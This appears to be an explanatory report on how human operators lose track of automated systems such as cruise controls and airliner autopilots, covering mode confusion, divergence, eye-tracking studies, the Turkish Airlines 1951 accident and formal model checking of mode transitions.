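# Operator-machine phase mismatch: how people fall out of step with automated systems, and how they recover

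## What it means for an operator and a machine to be out of phase

An operator who supervises an automated system, such as a pilot with an autopilot or a driver with cruise control, acts on a belief about the *task state*, which is what the machine is doing, what target it is set to reach and what it will do next. The operator and machine are out of phase when that belief is no longer true, or when it is true but the operator acts too late for the machine's current motion.

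"Phase mismatch" is a descriptive label for this condition, not an established technical term. Researchers have studied parts of it under other names. Cockpit researchers write about *mode confusion*, *automation surprise* and *divergence*. Baxter, Besnard and Riley, in *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, use "cognitive mismatch" for cases where a crew's mental model does not fit the actual situation. Engineers who study late corrections use *aircraft-pilot coupling* for unwanted motion that pilot and aircraft produce together. Most of the evidence comes from aviation. Barshi, writing in the safety magazine *HindSight*, follows the discussion of automation surprises from 1989 to 2024 and concludes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

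### The basic terms, in a car

In an invented example, a driver on a motorway sets the cruise control to 100 km/h and lifts her foot from the accelerator. Some minutes later a van cuts in ahead and she taps the brake. This puts the cruise control on standby, with the chosen speed still in memory, and a small symbol on the dashboard turns from green to grey without her noticing. The road runs gently downhill, so the car stays close to 100 km/h without help from the engine, and she still believes the cruise control is holding the speed. When the road levels out, the car begins to slow and a lorry closes up behind her.

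Active and standby are two *modes* of the cruise control. A mode is a setting in which a machine follows a particular set of rules and goals, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, when the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator, the car holds its speed if the cruise control is active and coasts if it is on standby. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, explain that modes have spread because designers add functions faster than they add buttons and displays, so several functions share one control.

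The symbol on the dashboard is a *mode annunciation*, the display that shows which mode is active or armed (ready to take over once some condition holds). An airliner has many more. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, gives about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes for a typical transport aircraft. In the generic display he describes, abbreviations for active modes are green and those for armed modes are white. On Boeing aircraft, a green box briefly surrounds a mode that has just changed, but Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which 30 to 40 percent of the changes went undetected.

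The driver's *mental model* is the understanding of the cruise control that she uses to predict its behavior. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) points out that such models tend to be fairly simple. A good model leaves out whatever the operator does not need to know, so simplicity causes trouble only when an omitted detail turns out to matter.

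*Mode confusion* can take two forms, both covered by the definition that Rosenkrans quotes. The operator may be wrong about which mode the machine is in, as the driver is, or may know the mode but misunderstand what it does. The driver would have made the second mistake if she had seen the grey symbol and taken it to mean that the car would resume 100 km/h by itself after a few seconds. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, lists difficulty in prediction as a separate source of mode problems. This separation is useful because an operator who knows what the machine is doing now can still be wrong about what it will do next.

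*Automation surprise* is the moment when the driver notices that the car is slowing. Writers use the phrase loosely. Andre and Degani call it "ill-defined yet commonly used", and Rushby and colleagues class mode confusion as one kind of automation surprise. The order of events is easier to follow if "confusion" means the false belief and "surprise" means the moment of noticing. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes events in that order. A gap opens between what the crew understands and what the automation is set up to do, is doing and is going to do, and the surprise comes later, when the aircraft doesn't behave as the crew expects. A confusion that never shows in the machine's behaviour may produce no surprise.

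### A formal version

Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, turns the idea into mathematics by treating the mental model as a specification and the machine as its implementation. The operator has no direct access to the machine, so the comparison is between the mental model, MMOD, and the machine's required behaviour as it reaches the operator through the senses, SENSE(REQ). Both sides keep only the events that bear on safety. Mode confusion exists if and only if

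MMOD ⋢ SENSE(REQ),

that is, if the perceived machine does not *refine* the mental model. Refinement has an exact meaning here. A *trace* is a sequence of events that can occur. A *failure* is a pair: a trace, together with a set of events that the process may refuse after that trace. The machine refines the model when every trace and every failure of the machine is also a trace and a failure of the model.

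In the invented case, the sequence "set speed, tap brake, road levels out, car slows" is a trace of the car but not of the driver's model, so refinement fails. Refinement only has to hold in one direction. A driver who thought "after I brake, the car may or may not hold its speed" would have a vaguer model than the true one, but by Bredereke's definition she would not be confused, because the car could do nothing that her model excludes. An operator is confused when the machine can act, or fail to act, in a way the operator has ruled out.

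### Wrong about the state, or late

In all of these cases the mismatch is in *state*, because the operator believes the wrong thing. A mismatch in *timing* can occur even when the operator has no false belief about the mode. Suppose the same driver knows that the cruise control is on standby. She sees the speed fall to 90 and presses the accelerator. The engine takes a second or two to respond, so she presses harder, and the car surges past 100. She lifts her foot, again too late, and the speed sinks back below it. Each correction suits the speed the car had a moment earlier. Repeated late corrections like these can keep an oscillation going, and in that case "phase" has its literal engineering sense.

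The two mismatches need different remedies. A clearer mode symbol would help the driver who holds a false belief but not the one whose corrections arrive late. In practice, though, either mismatch can cause the other.

A false belief makes a response late because the operator sees no reason to respond. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, a faulty radio altimeter kept the engines at idle during the approach, and the speed fell for 100 seconds. Dekker (2023) estimates that the first 70 seconds matched what the crew expected. That left them 30 seconds to notice that the plane was still slowing.

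Delay can also produce a false belief. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, observe that early automated systems gave quick feedback, so operators seemed to catch their errors fairly soon. More capable automation lengthens the interval between an input and its visible effect. A pilot who accidentally selects the wrong mode may see nothing unusual for a long time, and so go on believing the entry was correct.

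Bredereke found a subtler case in Rolland, an experimental wheelchair that follows a joystick but uses sonar to steer around obstacles by itself. He took the user's mental model from an interview and the chair's behaviour from its software, wrote both in a formal language and had a program compare them exhaustively. One of the confusions he found arises because the human senses work at different speeds, so the user can perceive the machine's reaction before its cause. Someone who feels the chair swerve before seeing the obstacle can easily draw the wrong conclusion about why it swerved, and so be wrong about the state the chair is in.

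### Divergence, and the points that follow it

*Divergence* is the broadest established term for a state mismatch. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, define it as an inconsistency between the operator's assumption of the system state and the actual state, "substantial enough to have consequential effects" on the outcome. The state can be a mode, an altitude or a sensor failure, although all eleven accidents they examined involved mode confusion.

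The gap must be consequential to count, because every operator's picture of a complex machine is incomplete and a little out of date. Without some threshold, everyone would be divergent all the time. If the invented driver had left the motorway and braked to a stop before the road levelled out, her false belief would not have counted because it would have changed nothing. Woods and Sarter's evidence suggests how much this condition excludes. Full simulations of flights reveal a variety of coordination problems between crew and automation. In ordinary operations, such breakdowns appear now and then, mostly without significant effect, and only a small number contribute to a near miss or an accident.

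The condition also makes divergence harder to identify. Whether a belief counts now depends on things outside the operator's head, such as the slope of the road and the lorry behind, and often nobody can tell until afterwards. In 2017, Abel and Hansman's *The Causes and Consequences of Divergence* applied the concept to air traffic controllers without this condition. It defines divergence as an inconsistency between the human's awareness of the system state and the actual state, and treats the consequences as a separate question. Controller divergence contributed to the hazard in 27, or 64 percent, of its cases from 2011 to 2015. Because those events had already gone wrong, the figure doesn't show how often controllers diverge on an ordinary day, and the same limit applies to any count that starts from accidents. Silva and Hansman's narrower definition suits the study of how mismatches do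 damage, and this report uses "divergence" in that sense from here on.

Four points mark the course of a divergence. The times for the driver are invented, like the rest of her case.

| Point | What happens | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The task state changes and the operator's assumption does not | 0 s: she taps the brake and the cruise control goes to standby |
| Detection | The operator notices that something is not as expected | 50 s: she notices that the car is slowing |
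| Re-convergence | The operator's assumption matches the actual state again | 70 s: she looks down and sees the grey symbol |
| Recovery, or harm | The system returns to a safe or intended condition, or fails to do so in time | 55 s: she presses the accelerator and the gap to the lorry opens again |

The driver recovers 15 seconds before she knows what happened. That order isn't strange, and it is why we distinguish the point of recovery from the point of understanding.

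An operator who detects a mismatch learns that a belief is wrong, but not which belief is right. If a car slows on a level road, its cruise control might be on standby, its engine might be failing, or a brake might be dragging. Woods and Sarter collected the questions that pilots ask in such moments, among them "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Operators ask these questions when they have detected a mismatch but have not yet re-converged. In most of the cases that Woods and Sarter studied, the crew detected the mismatch from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from a display of the automation's status. This kind of detection comes late almost by definition, because the aircraft must first do something wrong, and it may leave too little time to recover.

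Re-convergence can be partial. The driver who sees the grey symbol knows the mode again, but unless she realizes that her tap on the brake changed it, she will make the same mistake the next time a van cuts in.

An operator can recover without understanding what happened, because many safe actions work whatever the cause. Pressing the accelerator restores speed when the cruise control is on standby, and switching off an autopilot returns control to the pilot whichever mode it was in. Woods and Sarter heard from airline training managers that the most important thing to learn is when to click the automation off. In an experiment by Sarter and Woods, twenty airline pilots flew a mission on a part-task simulator, a device that reproduces only some of the cockpit. During an aborted takeoff, they had to disengage the autothrottle, the system that sets engine thrust automatically, to gain full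 manual control. Sixty-five percent were not aware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, but one of them said afterwards that he had only been trying to follow standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. One pilot is too few to estimate how often this happens, but his case shows that a correct action does not prove a correct belief, so an experimenter who times only the first correct action measures recovery and learns little about re-convergence.

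Sarter and Woods report that in the airliner crash at Bangalore, the crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact. By then it was too late to recover because the engines were at idle.

### Faults, skill and being out of the loop

A mismatch differs from a machine fault. Replacing the driver's cruise control with a new one of the same design would not prevent her false belief, because nothing in the old one had failed. Woods and Sarter note that designers, when shown evidence of such breakdowns, often answer that the system "performed as designed". That may well be true, but it does little to explain the breakdown. According to Sarter and Woods, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine in which the same action means different things in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, likewise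 attributes the breakdown to the human-machine system rather than to either part alone. A fault can still start a mismatch, as the radio altimeter fault did on flight 1951. The fault then causes the changed state, and the mismatch is the crew's ignorance of the change.

Lack of skill is no better as a general explanation. The best evidence is an incident that Degani himself had with a cruise control. On a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour, he set the cruise control to that speed. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the accelerator to drive at 60. By the time he reached his exit ten miles later, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He released the accelerator on the downhill ramp, planning to take the curve at the end slowly. Just below 40, the cruise control took hold and the car jolted forward. He lost control of the car as it ran into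 the intersection, which happened to be empty.

Andre and Degani examined the states of that system. The driver controls the speed manually both when the cruise control is on with no speed set and when a speed is set and engaged but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator. The switches look the same in both states, and the car had no indicator to distinguish them. If the driver releases the accelerator, the car keeps slowing in the first state, but in the second the cruise control takes over at the set speed. Even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not have told from the controls which would happen. Andre and Degani's argument depends on their own rule that the display alone should reveal the state, without the driver having to remember past actions. A driver who remembered pressing the button ten miles back would have known, but the rule is a reasonable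 demand on design because people forget.

Operators can also fail to use knowledge they have. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's aborted takeoff correctly described the active modes in the debriefing but had not applied that knowledge during the takeoff. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge *inert*. Training matters, and pilots with more experience of the automation made better use of its modes, but a mismatch alone does not show that an operator is unskilled.

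People who watch a machine work for long periods and seldom intervene gradually lose awareness and manual practice, a condition called being *out of the loop*. It makes mismatches more likely and recovery harder, but either condition can exist without the other. A bored supervisor may know exactly which mode is active but be badly out of practice at taking over. Degani, by contrast, was out of phase even though he had been controlling the speed with his own foot for ten miles. He understood what the car was doing at 60 miles per hour but was wrong about what it would do at 40.

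## How operators lose track of what the machine is doing

Operators track the task state in a loop. They use their mental model of the machine to predict what it will do next, then check the displays where a change should appear. They compare the readings with their prediction and update what they believe the machine's state to be, which becomes the basis for the next prediction. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research into mode awareness, calls this kind of monitoring "knowledge-driven" because it depends on what the operator knows about the system's behavior.

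The driver in the invented cruise-control case may know, if asked, that braking suspends the cruise control. But when the van cuts in, she is thinking about the van. She doesn't expect the symbol on the dashboard to change, so she doesn't look at it, and her assumed state remains "active". She therefore expects the car to hold its speed. On the downhill stretch the speedometer does stay close to 100, so each glance at it reinforces her mistake.

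The outcome alone doesn't show which step failed. A driver can end up with the same false belief because he never learned what the brake does to the cruise control, because he knows but doesn't look, or because he sees the grey symbol but doesn't think about what it means. Researchers have separated these failures in the cockpit by questioning pilots, planting events in simulated flights and recording where the pilots look.

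### Gaps in the mental model

Sarter and Woods used three methods to examine pilots' mental models of the flight management system (FMS) on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots enter a route into the FMS, with the altitudes and speeds they want along it, and the system can then fly it without further instructions. For quick changes, they can instead dial a heading, speed or altitude into the *mode control panel*, a separate set of knobs and buttons.

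Sarter and Woods began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for particular occasions when the flight management system (FMS) had surprised them. The 135 pilots who replied had flown the type for an average of 944 hours. Thirty-eight of their reports concerned the logic of *vertical navigation*, the mode in which the FMS calculates a descent path and follows it. Many of these pilots could not picture the calculated path, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do to follow it.

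One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, with all the necessary modes engaged, the aircraft flew on level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew did not realize that the altitude they had entered early in the flight would affect the descent much later. By the time they found the reason and started down, they were well above the planned path. The computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it, which caused an alert at air traffic control.

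Only 15 percent of the pilots answered, and those who had been surprised were probably the most likely to respond. The survey is therefore a good guide to the kinds of trouble that occur, but not to how often they occur. It also misses any unexpected behavior that pilots didn't notice. For these reasons, Sarter sat in on fifteen training sessions in which ten crews were learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine tasks. In the later sessions, their errors and questions concerned how the parts of the system affect each other, which had also troubled the experienced pilots in the survey. Six of the crews paired a pilot who already knew automated cockpits with one who did not, and the newcomers sometimes kept questions to themselves because they felt they were slowing the training down.

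Sarter and Woods then built their simulator experiment, the one with the aborted takeoff, around the trouble spots they had found. Fourteen pilots with experience of the aircraft and six finishing their training each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The experimenters planted events that required particular knowledge, and in quiet phases they asked the pilots what the system would do next.

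Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. More than fourteen showed deficiencies on seven other tasks. One of these was an aborted takeoff, which the experimenters set at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, whereas above that speed the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

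Another task concerned the approach mode, which steers the aircraft down radio beams to the runway. Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would leave this mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots could name all three ways to do it, and seven could name none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button a second time. In a real emergency, a pilot who tried a wrong method first would lose time close to the ground.

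Experience closed some of these gaps. Five of the six newcomers entered new targets but forgot to engage the mode that would use them, nine times in all. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. Other gaps persist because pilots can get through almost every flight with a few familiar methods and rarely encounter the situations that would reveal an error in their model of the system. After the simulated flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

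An operator's wrong mental model of a machine may grow stronger with use if it usually works. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study of the Turkish Airlines accident for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) cites research in which misconceptions became harder to change when they had served people well in most circumstances. He adds that pilots who stay on one aircraft type for many years move further and further from their technical training on it.

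### Looking where change is expected

A pilot who understands the automation well still has to look in the right place at the right time. In a modern airliner, the mode annunciations sit at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows speed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude. Researchers can use eye trackers, which record where the gaze rests, to measure how often pilots look at the annunciations.

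Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the most informative of these experiments in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter in the other seat. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports as the main result that the mode annunciations received 2.5 percent of the pilots' scanning. The average glance at them lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Pilots much preferred to watch what the aircraft itself was doing.

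The 2.5 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, because a one-word label takes less time to read than a moving scale and may need no attention for long periods while the mode stays the same. A real crew also has two pilots who can look at the label. Sarter describes a study by Dill and Young (2015) in which ten airline crews flew a variety of approaches, and at least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode annunciations for about 12 percent of the flight.

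Dekker reports more revealing figures on whether pilots look when a mode has just changed. They come from a 2001 paper by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, who sorted the changes by whether the pilot had made them and, if not, whether the pilot was likely to expect them. A box surrounds each new annunciation for ten seconds, so the first column of figures covers the time when the change was easiest to see.

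| Kind of mode change | Pilot had not looked after 10 seconds | Pilot had not looked after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic and expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic and unexpected | 62% | 40% |

Pilots were less likely to look at an automatic change when they had no reason to expect it, as the loop predicts. Unexpected changes are the ones pilots most need to see, and the box did not make up for the missing expectation. But expectation explains only part of the results in the table, because pilots also failed to look at almost half of the changes they probably did expect.

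Pilots often ignored the changes they had made themselves, probably because they had just pressed the button and felt no need to check. Dekker notes that pilots seem to use the mode control panel, where they make their selections, as a main source of information about what the aircraft will do. The panel shows what the pilot has asked for, but the aircraft may not be able to do it yet. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, eight of the twenty pilots engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, which the system required before it would descend. They were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

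A second pilot does not reliably notice the mode changes that the first one misses. In a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, both pilots wore eye trackers during twelve flights. For about two in five mode changes, neither pilot looked at the annunciation. The airline required pilots to check each new annunciation and then call it out, but they followed this procedure in full for 29 of 512 changes.

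Pilots are especially likely to skip mode callouts when they are busy. Goteman and Dekker (2007) observed 19 flights and found that crews left out about 15 percent of mode callouts overall, but 21 of 40 when workload was high. Their conversation with air traffic control did not suffer. Dekker infers that crews regard talking to people as part of the main job and announcing modes as a secondary task. As a result, crews check the automation least during a busy approach, when its mode is likely to change several times within a few minutes.

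### Looking without understanding

Eye tracking also shows that pilots can look directly at a mode annunciation without taking in the information. During the 2007 experiment, the experimenters three times displayed a mode that should not have appeared in that phase of flight. Ten to twelve of the twenty pilots looked at each false annunciation. According to Sarter, only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once, early in the descent.

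This test was unusually hard in one respect, because the experimenters changed only the label and the aircraft flew as before. A pilot who checked the speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong, and might reasonably have given the label little thought. The experiment shows that pilots do not routinely check whether an annunciation makes sense, but not that they would have missed a wrong mode with visible effects.

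Another event in the same flights comes closer to answering that question. A controller changed the cruising altitude, and when the pilot entered the new figure, the system switched to a vertical navigation mode called VNAV ALT. In this mode the aircraft holds its altitude and does not start down at the planned point unless the pilot takes a further step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the twenty pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other sixteen, nine had looked at the annunciation but done nothing, and seven had not looked at it.

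Telling pilots to scan the display more often might have helped those seven. It would have done little for the nine, who saw the correct mode name but did not realize it meant the descent would not begin, because their mental model was too incomplete to interpret it. Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised and could not explain it. A gap in the mental model can therefore break the loop in two places, since the pilot may have no reason to look at the display or may be unable to interpret it.

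Operators can also lose track because their attention is elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot's eyes may rest on an instrument while the pilot thinks about a holiday or listens to a complicated radio instruction. They also cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), in which almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. People can overlook something unexpected even where they are looking, and they can notice movement from the corner of the eye without ever looking at it directly. Eye-movement records can therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate what a pilot noticed, though a pilot who never looks at a small printed word is unlikely to have read it.

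Operators can also miss a wrong mode when its effects are visible. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked twelve airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly engaged a different mode, which holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft sank quickly below the intended path. Ten of the twelve pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had departed significantly from the path. They were at the controls monitoring the approach, and the aircraft's behavior showed the error as well as the mode label did. The sample is too small for the exact proportion to mean much, but the result is evidence against relying on the aircraft's behavior, instead of the mode annunciations, to reveal an error quickly.

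### Weak feedback

The displays are also partly responsible for these failures. An annunciation names a mode, but the pilot must work out what the aircraft will do next. According to Dekker, the pilot must have learned what the label means and must divert attention from something else to read it. The label is also the same whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot wants or is about to stop doing it. By contrast, a moving speed scale shows the change as it happens.

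In an experiment described in Sarter's review, Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them what the instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered the altitude, speed and engine power well. They could often report that some automatic mode was engaged, but not which one.

Much of the other information about the automation is scattered around the cockpit. Pilots surveyed by Sarter and Woods described a trap in the FMS. If a pilot reduces the cruising speed on one page, the descent speed on another page stays the same, so the aircraft flies slowly as instructed until the top of the descent and then speeds up. Nothing on the page in use prompts the pilot to compare the two speeds. The pilot has to remember that the second one exists, and so make up for the weak display with a better mental model.

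Weak feedback also keeps a pilot's mental model of the system from improving. A pilot who presses a button and gets the expected result learns that the method works, even if it worked for a different reason than the pilot thought. If the system does something odd and the display doesn't explain it, the pilot may correct the flight path and never find out what happened. Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when feedback is poor, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the machine acts without an immediately preceding command. All three conditions were present on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

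### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The flight was approaching Amsterdam Schiphol on the morning of 25 February 2009. The captain, an instructor, had almost 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737. The first officer, who was flying, was on his seventeenth flight on the 737. Controllers held the aircraft at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway less than 5.5 nautical miles out. By then it was above the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path. To reach the beam, the crew selected a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. They had to descend and slow down at the same time, which in a 737-800 requires the engines to be at idle. The autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle.

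The left-hand radio altimeter was faulty and gave the height above the ground as minus 7 feet. Because the flaps were also extended and the aircraft was no longer holding its altitude, this reading triggered *retard flare*, an autothrottle mode meant for the last moments before touchdown. In this mode the autothrottle keeps the engines at idle whatever speed the crew has selected, and pulls the thrust levers back if a pilot pushes them forward. Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the right-hand altimeter, continued to follow the glideslope, raising the nose further and further to stay on it as the speed fell.

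The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty. They were using the right-hand autopilot and flight control computer, and the training and manuals for the 737 gave pilots good reason to think that this was enough. But the autothrottle on this aircraft always took its height from the left altimeter. Dekker found no mention of this in the material available to pilots. If he is right, even a crew that remembered its training perfectly would have had no reason to expect the landing mode.

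The pilots may never have looked at the annunciation. When it changed, the captain had probably just selected the descent mode and was setting an altitude and a rate of descent, then watching the glideslope marker on the other side of the display. No recording shows where he was looking. If either pilot did look, he saw "RETARD", which on this aircraft stands for both the landing mode and an ordinary descent mode, in which the autothrottle brings the engines to idle and later resumes protecting the speed. The autothrottle's part of the display does not distinguish the two. A pilot who knew the system thoroughly might have realized that neither mode belonged there, because the usual annunciation at this point is "MCP SPD", for the speed set on the mode control panel, but to anyone else the word described exactly what the crew wanted the engines to do.

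The aircraft's behavior then reinforced the false belief. The speed had risen to 174 knots in the descent, and the crew needed to reduce it first to 160 and then to 143, the target for landing with the flaps fully extended, so the first 70 of the 100 seconds looked normal. The autothrottle should then have added power to hold 143 knots, but the thrust levers stayed at idle. The annunciation still read "RETARD", and the speed kept falling as before.

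Most automation surprises begin when an aircraft does something new that the crew did not expect, such as climbing or turning. Here the crew had to notice that the speed trend and the mode had not changed. Unlike a change, a missing change cannot catch the attention of someone who is not looking for it. To notice it, an operator has to know that a change is due and when, and has to check at about that time. Dekker cites studies in which people monitoring other dynamic processes had the same difficulty. Something similar happened in the experiment by Sarter and Woods, who switched off the glideslope signal during the final descent. The indication disappeared from the display that the pilots were looking at, and some of them took several minutes to notice.

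The crew of flight 1951 were also busy with the landing checklist, which required them to look at switches and lights all over the cockpit. They went through it during almost exactly the same 30 seconds in which the speed fell below its target. The captain read it from a large card. When Dekker tried this in the left seat of a 737, he found that holding the card in one of the most natural places hid the speed display. The runway lights were probably coming into view as well. The pilots noticed the loss of speed only when the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off.

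Dekker's explanation is more convincing for why the crew missed the mode than for why they missed the speed. The eye-tracking studies give good reason to think that a crew could miss or misread "RETARD". But the same studies find that pilots look at the speed often, and Boeing's procedures required the crew to monitor it throughout the approach. Many airlines also tell pilots to abandon an approach if they have not finished the landing checklist by a certain height, often 1,000 feet, and Dekker accepts that competing demands on attention are an important reason for that rule. Some writers would call the lapse complacency, though other researchers dispute that diagnosis. Dekker answers that people are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods, and that telling them to watch harder does not change this.

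He also concedes that evidence of what a crew did can never fully establish why they did it. His account of the captain's card and the pilots' glances is a reconstruction, and someone else could explain those seconds differently. The shared label on the display and the 70 seconds of normal-looking deceleration are better established, because they come from the aircraft's design and the flight record and would have been the same with a different crew.

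## How machines change state without the operator knowing

On flight 1951, a faulty altimeter reading triggered a landing mode that kept the engines at idle. Nobody on board had selected that mode, and the display marked the change with a word that the crew had reason to expect. This was a *hidden transition*, a change in the machine's state that the operator neither commands nor notices. The machine may give no sign of the change, or the operator may miss the sign.

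### Three recurring patterns

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais sort the poor designs known from accident analyses into three groups in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014). In the first, the machine changes mode without any action by the operator at that moment. In the second, it ignores or overrides a command. In the third, a command has a side effect on another function.

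Rolland, the experimental wheelchair, changes mode by itself when it steers around an obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that the user did not ask for this mode and probably does not notice it, so the user is unlikely to steer back after passing the obstacle. With a simpler design, the chair would then continue on the wrong course. Rolland's software therefore stores the original heading and returns to it after the detour, provided the user has not moved the joystick. This corrects the course, although the mode change remains hidden from the user.

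A phone system can ignore a caller's command. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu retell a scenario that Bredereke found by analyzing a phone system. A caller puts one person on hold, phones the emergency number and gets information to pass on. The caller then tries to put the emergency call on hold and return to the first person, but the phone does not allow this for emergency calls. The same action worked moments earlier, so the caller has good reason to expect it to work again.

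*Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) describes an autopilot in which turning the altitude dial can have a side effect. Turning the dial normally changes the altitude at which the aircraft will level off. If the aircraft has already begun to level off, the same turn also changes the autopilot's mode, and in some cases it removes the limit on the climb.

According to the research that Pizziol and colleagues cite, these designs become risky when the machine also gives poor feedback.

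### Comparing the machine with the mental model

A designer can look for such problems by comparing the machine with the operator's mental model. The designer writes each as a *state machine*, which lists the possible states and the transitions each event causes.

Bredereke and Lankenau give a minimal example in which a machine has four modes but the user's mental model has only three. The machine accepts two inputs, a and b. If the user enters a four times, the machine outputs x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the user again expects x, y, z, x, but the machine outputs x, y, z, z. The machine and the mental model get out of step at the second input, but the user cannot tell until the fourth.

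Someone testing this machine by hand might never try the sequence with b in it. A *model checker* is a program that explores every combination of states the two state machines can reach when run side by side, and prints the sequence of events that leads to any disagreement. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, contrasts this with simulator trials, where a test pilot behaves more like an ordinary pilot than a state machine does but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In hardware design, he notes, a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial test of the real thing. The comparison assumes that the machine's rules stay fixed, which is not true of machines that learn or retune themselves.

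### The MD-88 that did not level off

Rushby demonstrated the method on an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer, who reported the event, called it the "kill-the-capture bust". "Bust" is slang for climbing through an assigned altitude.

The autopilot's *pitch mode* determines whether the aircraft holds a chosen vertical speed, climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed, or holds its present altitude. A separate setting, *altitude capture*, must be armed for the aircraft to level off at the altitude selected on the dial; otherwise it keeps climbing. When capture is armed and the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to another pitch mode, labelled ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot also disarms capture when it makes this switch.

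The crew had leveled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The last two columns of the table compare what the autopilot was going to do with what a pilot would assume if they believed that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture setting | Will the aircraft level off at 5,000 feet? | The pilot's assumption |
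|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain selects 5,000 feet, which arms capture, and a climb of 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot begins to level off | ALT CAP | Disarmed | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, he turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Disarmed | No | Yes |
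| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | Disarmed | No | No |

At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. His remark suggests that he was only partly back in step with the automation. He was right that capture was not armed, but it had armed earlier, and he had cancelled the leveling-off by turning the wheel. A pilot who thinks capture never armed may well turn the wheel at the same point on another flight.

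The display indicated the change by blanking the window that lists armed modes. But nobody can read a display and react in a tenth of a second, so the captain had almost certainly started to move his hand before the transition. At 4,000 feet per minute, he then had roughly 15 seconds to notice that the letters ALT had disappeared.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and the capture setting. His version of the pilot's mental model has one, the assumed capture, which is true from the moment the pilot arms capture until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. The two descriptions agree as long as

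assumed capture = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is ALT CAP).

The right-hand side is true whenever the autopilot is going to level off by itself. Each possible event is a rule that changes some of the variables. For example, if the aircraft nears the selected altitude while capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and the setting becomes disarmed, but the assumed capture doesn't change. A program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") applied the rules in different orders until it had either found a case where the equation was false or tried every case. In 0.24 seconds it found one, a sequence of three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The sequence in the table is the same, except that the pilot also presses the airspeed button.

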